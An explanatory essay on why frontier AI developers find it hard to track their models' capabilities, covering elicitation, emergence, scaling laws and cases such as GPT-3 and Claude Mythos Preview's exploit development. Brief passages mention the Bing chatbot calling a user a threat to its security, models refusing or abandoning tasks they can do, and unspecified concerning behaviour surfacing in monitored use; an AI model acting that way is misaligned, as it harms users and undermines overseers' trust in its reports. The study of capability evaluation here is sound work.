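# Why frontier AI developers find it hard to track the full range of their models' capabilities

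## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model is a single piece of software that can attempt tasks in almost any field, such as debugging a program, summarising a contract, translating a letter or answering a question about chemistry. Developers need to know what their models can do so that they can decide who gets access and which safeguards to build. They only partly know this, and they learn most of what they know by testing models that already exist.

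This follows from how the models are trained. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the process in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. For text, the network usually has to predict the next fragment of a word. When it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips, the developer has a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on either people's preferences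 or what a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem.

An engineer who writes payroll software starts from a list of functions, such as working out the tax and printing the payslip, and can point to the lines of code that perform each one. A model's developer chooses the data, the rewards and the size of the network, and whatever abilities help to reduce the error end up in the weights without labels. Developers do aim at particular abilities, and a company that wants a model that programs better will train it on a lot of programming, but this doesn't produce a list of everything the model can do. The developer has to compile a *capability inventory*, a record of what its model can and cannot do, afterwards from the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, so developers also lack an agreed set of headings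 for the inventory.

### A model, a task and some conditions

Before testing whether a model can find the fault in a computer program, the tester has to decide what counts as an instance of the task, what counts as success and what the background conditions will be, as the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They compare this to testing a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Someone must first decide how good the light is, how long he gets with each vase and whether he may pick it up. For a language model, the corresponding choices include the wording of the prompt, the method for drawing an answer from the model's probabilities, and any software wrapped around the model.

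A tester can give the model the faulty program under different conditions. In the simplest test, the tester pastes in 300 lines of code, asks what is wrong and accepts the first answer. The model has to work out what the program would do without running it. Suppose it finds the fault one time in five.

Now the tester adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model can run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. This is a different job. Nobody needs to predict what the program will do when the computer can report it, so a model that was poor at the bare question may be good at this one. (If the fault shows up only once in ten thousand runs, the tools may add very little.)

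The tester could also keep the bare question and allow ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts are rarely independent: a model that misreads a line once will tend to misread it again. A user also benefits only if she can pick the right answer out of the ten. She can test ten repairs to a program by trying each one, but she can't test ten conflicting medical diagnoses that way.

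So the same model, with the same weights, finds the fault 20% of the time under some conditions and up to 89% under others, and neither is the single correct figure. *Capability* here therefore means what a model can do under stated conditions: the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that without those conditions, a capability claim is only a claim about one testing configuration. Its audit of academic papers that evaluate language models found that they routinely leave the conditions out. For example, many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models reported which setting the researchers had used. Developers' own documents may do better, but many readers learn what "AI" can do from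 academic papers like these.

A claim that a model can do a task should also state how often it succeeds. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, expresses ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, which may be very different from the time the model takes. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Someone could therefore truthfully have said that the same system could do two-hour tasks or 25-minute tasks, depending on how many failures they would accept.

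### Can do and tends to do

A model's capabilities are also distinct from its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In this reference, *propensity* refers more precisely to what a model tends to do when nobody steers it towards or away from the behaviour. A model may be able to write a threatening letter but almost never write one unasked.

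*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between ability and propensity mathematically. A standard model from test theory gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. Too much or too little of a propensity can lower it, so the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the result. Here θ is the propensity, and success is likely when it lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂ and becomes less likely as it moves outside them.

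Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that seeks risk too readily picks the third option, and one that avoids it too strongly picks the first. Both answers are wrong, but neither shows that the model can't multiply. Across six families of models, the researchers predicted results better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

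Test scores complicate an inventory of capabilities because they mix what a model can do with what it tries to do. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an interview Filan published in 2024, METR co-founder Beth Barnes describes models giving up on a task, replying that they can't do that sort of thing, or responding with a question for a user who isn't there. She doesn't regard these as real limits on capability. Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". By this they mean only that aiming at X is the best explanation of the output, without implying any mental state. On this account, a tester should set aside refusals and answers to other questions, then count successes among the remaining outputs. But the tester then needs a way to tell which outputs were aimed at the task, and if most weren't, the rest may be too few to support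 a conclusion.

### Why a failure proves so little

The second part of Harding and Sharadin's definition is that a model is able to do X if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. A tester can establish the ability by finding one such set, but to establish that the model is unable, they would have to show that it fails under every set, and nobody can test every prompt, tool and budget.

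Leaving statistical noise aside, a model's measured success rate is a lower bound on the highest rate anyone could get from it, because a test covers only one or a handful of the conditions that users could set up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to developers' own tests. These show what the model did with one company's prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget, and an outsider with better software or more computing power may get better results. The paper recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

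*Elicitation* is the work of raising the measured score towards that maximum. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the main techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, using scaffolds, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The *elicitation gap* is the remaining difference between a model's performance in a test and the best performance a skilled user could obtain from it.

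A model's failure can still be some evidence that it lacks an ability. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, its staff helped the model where they expected quick improvement. For instance, a person operated the web browser for it, and staff corrected some of its recurrent mistakes. The model still got stuck at the next obstacle, which is better evidence of inability than an unaided failure would have been. The staff had also forecast how often the public would later elicit abilities that they had missed, and Barnes says the number of surprises was at the low end of what they expected. This is one organisation's recollection of one early model, which METR couldn't fine-tune, so it doesn't justify much confidence about later models. Barnes's summary in Filan's interview was "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds." She would find it more reassuring if a model failed to learn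 a skill that the task plainly requires even after direct training on examples of it, but she adds that models usually do learn from a reasonably large set of examples.

### When a success proves little as well

All of this assumes that the test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but this is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin, who give this example, propose checking that the answer changes when something relevant to the task changes, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as writing "plus" instead of the symbol. A model that is really adding will pass both checks.

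Researchers have found less artificial cases. The language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on the fact that sentences sharing many words often do follow. When researchers wrote examples in which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. GPT-4 turned out to have memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect. In both cases the score overstated the model's ability, so it was a lower bound only on performance on those particular questions.

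A single success is also weak evidence because it may be luck. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is wholly absent, partly present, and robustly present. One unprompted, unmemorised success disproves the claim that it is wholly absent, but supporting the claim that it is robustly present takes repeated successes across varied instances. How many are needed depends on the stakes. A model that gets the tax right one time in ten is useless as an accountant's assistant, but the same success rate at producing working weapon designs is alarming.

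### Where developers write down what they find

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model's capabilities in some domain. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual range, from quick automated question sets to studies in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. The slower kinds can give stronger evidence about real harm but cost far more.

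Developers commonly publish the results of pre-release testing in a *system card*, a report on the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. This is the closest thing to a public inventory of the model's capabilities, though it covers only what the developer chose to test and disclose.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most depend on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

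The lower-bound argument matters most when a developer wants to release a model without the stronger safeguards. The developer then has to maintain that the model is below the threshold, which is a claim about what the model cannot do. Tests are much better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't.

### Three gaps

A developer's knowledge can fall short in three separate ways, and the faulty program will serve to tell them apart.

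Suppose the developer tests the model on faults in Python but never on faults in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run. The tests then have a gap in *coverage*, the share of the relevant tasks and conditions that they sample. Such gaps are normal. Harding and Sharadin observe that no benchmark exists for most capabilities of interest, and that people infer these capabilities from results on broader tests.

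Suppose instead that the developer does test the model on COBOL, but only with the bare question and a single attempt. The recorded score is too low, because a bank's programmer with a scaffold and a free afternoon would get more out of the model. The difference between the two results is called the elicitation gap.

Or suppose the tests include COBOL, tools and plenty of attempts, and the model repairs nearly everything. The score is right for the test but may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. They call the general pattern an "evaluation gap" and judge that tests overstate a system's practical usefulness more often than they understate it. How much this matters depends on the setting. *A Conceptual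 Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same result on the same ability can carry different weight in healthcare than in entertainment.

Working on one gap can leave the others unchanged. If a developer adds COBOL to its tests but still gives the model only the bare question, it gains an estimate of the model's COBOL ability where it had none, but that estimate is too low.

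## What have developers learned about their models only after testing them?

The best-known early case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI vice president of research who co-founded Anthropic, discussed it at a conference in February 2023. According to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, he said that OpenAI had found abilities it hadn't anticipated while training the model, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people before you discover some of the things" a model can do.

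Amodei said more about GPT-3's ability to write Python in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha. The ability surprised him because the conventional wisdom was that such models couldn't reason at all. OpenAI had done no work to produce it. The company had collected text from the web, and when staff looked through it, they found that perhaps 0.1% to 1% was Python. Amodei granted that GPT-3 could have memorised a lot of the code it wrote, but said it could also handle new situations and write programs that weren't anywhere on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

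Both accounts are one man's recollections, more than two years after the event. The tweet is also weaker evidence than it seems, because JavaScript is fairly similar to Python, and a company that had seen its model write one could have guessed that it could write the other. OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could do many things. *GPT 3*, an essay on early experiments with the model, describes OpenAI's launch page for outside developers, which had examples ranging from chatbots and legal discovery to homework grading and translation. But the company's list of the model's abilities was incomplete, and users added to it.

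Finding an ability also takes judgement about what counts as one. Amodei recalls that in 2019 OpenAI staff gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English. The model continued in French, but the translation was terrible, perhaps worse than one made by looking up each word in a dictionary. Amodei and his colleagues thought they were seeing the start of an ability that would improve with scale. Other people saw a bot that translated badly, and would not have listed translation among its abilities.

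### An ability that needed the right prompt

The ability to program in Python was easy to notice once someone asked for a program. GPT-3 and its successors also had an ability that didn't show when people prompted them in the usual way.

In 2022, people commonly tested a language model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each example answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual version gives only the answer, 11, while the new version first works out that two cans of three make six balls and then adds five. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. It answered 27 after the usual example, but after the worked example it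 wrote out its own steps and got the correct answer, 9.

Including step-by-step working in the prompt's examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and of PaLM, a Google model, on a standard set of mathematical word problems. Wei and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the weights already contained whatever was needed for the higher scores. They also tested two other explanations. To test whether the model only needed to produce more text before it answered, they had it print a row of dots first. To test whether the worked examples only reminded it of relevant knowledge, they put the working after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as the standard prompt. They concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

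*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that a model could be prompted to reason step by step without worked examples in the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised a GPT model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set of word problems. A developer who had tested the model only without that phrase would have underestimated its accuracy on the first set by 61 percentage points.

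The first of these papers appeared about a year and a half after GPT-3's release, and the second almost two years after. Those intervals only roughly measure how long the ability went unnoticed, because both groups tested a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. Their results don't show that the original would have gained as much.

At least one user had made part of this discovery earlier. The post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. The user got GPT-3 to break the job into steps, then ran one copy to pick out the first number in the list and another to keep the running total. This worked, although the model struggled with large sums, and the user reports nearly quitting several times before finding the right prompts. One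 reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled reply and asked for a tutorial. Another suspected that in demonstrations like these, the person often supplies much of the solution in the prompt. That is a fair worry about the post, in which the user and the model solved the problem together, but it applies much less to Kojima's result, where the person added the same sentence to every problem.

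### Claude Mythos Preview

At the 2023 conference, Amodei also worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. Three years later, his company had a model that was very good at them, but it found this out before general release.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone misuse it, and an *exploit* is a working method of doing so. An attacker needs both, and a model may be much better at one than at the other. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In its internal tests, the model's success rate at developing exploits unaided was near zero.

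Anthropic announced the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports what the company's staff had found over the preceding month. Opus 4.6 had earlier discovered a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser, all of which Mozilla has since fixed. When the staff asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. Because these are counts and not success rates, their ratio doesn't reliably measure how much better the new model is, but the difference is far too large to be luck.

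A second internal test showed a similar change. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and grades the worst failure from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten projects.

The staff put the model in an isolated environment with the software and, in essence, asked it to find a vulnerability. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training made such a request one evening and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. Unlike step-by-step reasoning, which testers missed because they asked in the wrong way, this ability showed up as soon as someone asked, and the surprise was how strong it was.

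Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was hard to measure. The model scored near the top of most of Anthropic's existing tests, so staff began using it to look for previously unknown flaws. These couldn't have been in the training data, so finding one was evidence of skill rather than memory. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that when Anthropic released the model, no public test of exploit development was difficult enough for it. For some weeks, then, the company knew the model had this ability and had impressive examples of it, but had no good way to measure it.

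Academic researchers published two harder tests within about a month. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious level of exploit on 21 of them. The only other model to reach that level was a rival that did so on two flaws, using its developer's own scaffold. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and the academics checked the results. The other test, ExploitGym, has 898 fixed flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

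### How large was the jump?

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is about 90 to 1 on the Firefox counts and about 10 to 1 on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym lead falls to about 6 to 1 when the count includes attempts that succeeded through a flaw other than the intended one. The measured size of the lead therefore depends heavily on the test, and the Firefox comparison, the easiest to quote, gives the largest ratio.

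Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to get around this by combining about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead by the same measure. So exploit development was already improving quickly, and an outsider who extended the trend line would have expected something like Mythos Preview in late 2026. Seven months is a large error for a company planning its safeguards, but a much smaller one than "from almost nothing to 181" suggests.

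Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a great advance at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and such a large search might have found many of the same flaws with older models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A startup called AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

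If those doubts are right, earlier models already had part of what looked like a new ability in April 2026, but nobody had paid to use it at scale. Those models could find flaws, and the developers' inventories may have understated how many they could find.

Epoch AI also found that some commentators were arguing about different versions of Mythos Preview. One was taken from partway through its development, and the other was a much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, so the people who saw no great difference between the two companies' models were right about the version they had results for. An inventory of capabilities has to name the exact version tested, because a result can go out of date before the model is released.

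### Did Anthropic train for it?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. By their account, the abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws make it better at exploiting them. (Whether a developer could have predicted such a consequence in advance is a separate problem.)

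A rival explanation is that Anthropic applied reinforcement learning directly to cybersecurity tasks. This would be fairly easy to arrange. A program can check whether an attack worked, which is far easier than devising one, and models can practise on an enormous supply of open-source software. Anthropic already had isolated environments for training models to write code, and it could convert the cyber tasks in its safety tests into training exercises. The pattern of scores also seems to fit. Mythos Preview improved much more at cyber tasks than in most other areas. A larger pretraining run tends to bring broad, modest gains, while a sharp rise in one field usually follows work aimed at that field.

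This argument is circumstantial. It relies on no inside information, and it contradicts a direct statement from people who had access to the training records. But "did not explicitly train" is a rather narrow phrase. It would still be true if Anthropic had trained the model intensively to find and repair bugs but never rewarded it for an exploit. In that case, the two explanations would differ mainly over how close the training was to the ability that emerged. An outsider would have to see the list of training tasks to settle the matter.

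If the rival explanation is right, Anthropic aimed for an ability and got more of it than expected. If Anthropic's account is right, a dangerous ability emerged without anyone aiming for it, and the company caught it because it already tested every model for cyber skills. That would be more worrying for other fields, because a developer might have released a model without noticing an equally large jump in an ability that no developer routinely tests.

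### Behaviour that turned up late

Some surprises cited as hidden capabilities are really about propensity, or how a model tends to behave. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within about a week, some of them had found that it could turn combative. The Washington Post describes a student in Germany who asked the chatbot what it knew about him, and it replied that he was a threat to its security. The surprise was that a chatbot Microsoft had presented as a benign search assistant gave a hostile reply to an ordinary question, since language models were already known to be capable of writing hostile sentences.

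Other cases are stranger and have even less to do with ability. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, describes how two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" and got a definition of "distribute". A tester would have had very little reason to try that word.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting staff use it internally, and has said that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Staff found the exploits by asking for them directly, as a good test of ability does. But a tendency may appear only in situations that no reviewer thought to create, or so rarely that a short review is likely to miss it. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a review of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of catching it, while 100,000 sessions of ordinary use would almost certainly reveal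 it. Longer monitoring would help to catch behaviour this rare, but more skilful prompting during the review wouldn't help much.

If a model does something without being asked that its testers had believed it couldn't do, they learn about both its ability and its propensity.

Testing one copy of a model at a time does not measure what many copies can do together. If a customer then runs a thousand copies that can send one another messages, the group might manage a job that no single copy could.

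### Why the cases give no rate

These cases show that developers miss some of their models' abilities, and that users or later testers sometimes find them. They don't show how often this happens. Nobody can say, for instance, that a developer typically finds 95% of a model's significant abilities before release, because that calculation needs the total number of abilities, including the ones nobody has found. CFG compares the testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

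These discoveries are hard to count because the field has no agreed categories for capabilities. The JavaScript websites could count as a separate discovery or as another instance of GPT-3's coding. Two people reviewing the same model's history could reasonably arrive at totals as different as three and thirty.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because newspapers and researchers write about the striking ones. A model that turned out to be slightly better at Portuguese contract law than its developer supposed would go unreported, which makes misjudgments look rarer than they are. Models that did just what their developers expected also go unreported, which has the opposite effect, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger. METR's staff recall that GPT-4 produced fewer surprises than they had forecast. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that includes successes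 as well as failures, but it covers a single model from 2023.

A long period without discoveries is hard to interpret for the same reason. It might mean that there is little left to find, or that people have kept testing in the same ways. In 2021 a developer could have repeatedly tested a large language model on arithmetic with the usual prompt, got a poor score each time, and grown more confident that the score reflected the model's ability.

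## Why can developers not predict a model's abilities from its training?

Before training a model, developers can forecast fairly accurately what its average error at predicting text will be. But it is hard to work out from that number which tasks the model will be able to do, so developers have more to discover after training.

Researchers call a model's prediction error its *loss*. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on each token is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

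A *scaling law* is a formula that relates this average to the size of the training run. The form that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe as the most widely used is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other letters from small models. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If α were 0.3, doubling the number of weights would shrink the second term by about 19%. A developer can fit the formula to a series of cheap training runs and then calculate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

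Even predicting a model's loss takes care. Before each run, the developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the weights. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings for each size of small model, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Their largest model had 268 million weights, about 650 times fewer than GPT-3. They also warn that extrapolating the loss to larger models compounds small errors.

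### What the average leaves out

Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) was the first clear statement of the wider problem, which is that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

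Suppose one token in a million in the test text is the answer to a sum, and a small model gives those answers a probability of 0.1 while a larger one gives them 0.99. The larger model can do sums reliably and the smaller one cannot, but this improvement lowers the average loss by only about 0.000002, which nobody would notice in the overall figure.

In one example from Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80% right. In another example, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

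Loss is more closely linked to ability than these cases suggest, but only among models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier research which found that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss. Models trained on different data can have quite different abilities even when their losses are nearly identical. Even when the link holds, a developer learns only that two models are alike. If nobody has tested either model on a task, the developer can't tell from their matching losses whether they can do it.

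### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it. A developer who extended the flat part of the line would predict that the next model would fail too.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM, which had about three times as many weights as GPT-3, later beat chance on the test without that change.

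Tests on small models can also mislead developers about which techniques will work on larger ones. Step-by-step prompting gave no advantage over ordinary prompting until models reached roughly 100 billion weights. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones, though other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion weights, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion.

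Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and it scores a point only if all 50 are right. If the steps are independent, its chance of scoring is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 50 are right |
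|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

As a family of models moves steadily down this table, the middle column shows improvement from the start, but the last column shows almost none until accuracy on each step passes 0.90. A limited number of test questions makes the improvement even harder to detect. At 0.90, a test of 100 questions has about a 60% chance of recording no successes, which would make the model seem to lack the ability completely.

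Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by roughly the number of digits someone would have to correct, instead of all-or-nothing, the sharp jump became a smooth curve. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing score. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model rates the correct option highest.

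### When a smooth curve helps

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual progress, but called this an incomplete explanation because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer, which is that picking a label is also all-or-nothing, since a small change in probabilities can move the model from the wrong label to the right one.

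Wei and colleagues have a stronger point about six of the emergent tasks, where they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. This confirmed that the models were making progress the scores didn't show, but it didn't let the researchers predict how large a model would have to be before the scores rose.

The scoring rule probably explains much of why abilities seem to appear suddenly, but much less of why they are hard to predict. Users also often care about the all-or-nothing score. If an exploit needs 50 correct steps, one with 49 may be useless, so an attacker would experience a rise in per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 as a sudden change, even if accuracy had improved smoothly.

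To predict that change, a developer would have had to measure earlier models' accuracy on each step. It would have needed to know in advance that the task mattered, have a correct solution to compare with, and be able to tell where each step begins and ends. The forecast also has to be very precise. If the developer predicts an accuracy of 0.97 per step on a 50-step task and the true figure is 0.99, it will expect the model to succeed 22% of the time, but the model will succeed 60% of the time.

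Steps in real tasks aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can notice and fix its own mistakes will succeed more often than its initial accuracy on each step implies. If it gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 95%, and its success rate on a 50-step task is 7.7% instead of 0.5%. So a developer would also have to forecast how well the model corrects itself.

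Smoother scores were not enough to make results predictable even on ordinary multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests. On one science exam, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rose closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total for the listed options, the close relationship held for only about 40%.

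Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options change too. On a question with two options, a small model might give the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give them 0.04 and 0.05, and so answer incorrectly even though the probability of the right option has doubled. To forecast the score, a developer also has to forecast the probability of each wrong option. Switching to a smoother score, of the kind that had removed the jumps in 2023, did not fix this.

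Some jumps may also be real changes inside the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour in small models, measured with continuous internal measures that don't have the thresholds Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected to. This is evidence that not every jump is an artefact, but it doesn't show how common such changes are in large models.

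### What reinforcement learning adds

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, but the models people use have also been post-trained, and the effect of post-training varies a lot from task to task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected test results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only the best 2% of post-trained models would exceed. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to this score on a test that mostly requires knowledge, but well below it on hard maths and instruction following. A developer who knew only how pretraining had gone would therefore know much less about a model's abilities in those last two areas.

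The boundary can also move. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of what they expected. In maths, newer models kept scoring above it with the same pretraining compute, as one would expect if post-training methods were improving. These results are useful, but they come from models with openly available weights, each period after the first lasted only three months, and the checks stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. A developer planning its largest ever model needs a forecast outside that range.

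Reinforcement learning also makes forecasting harder because what a model learns in one field can carry over to others. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests may learn to split a job into parts, check each result and try another approach after a failure. The same habits could help it plan a chemistry experiment or work through a set of accounts. If they raised its accuracy per step from 0.95 to 0.99 in a field where the developer hadn't trained or tested it, its success rate on 50-step tasks there would rise from about 8% to about 60%. How much carries over presumably varies between fields, and the developer can find out only by testing the model in each one.

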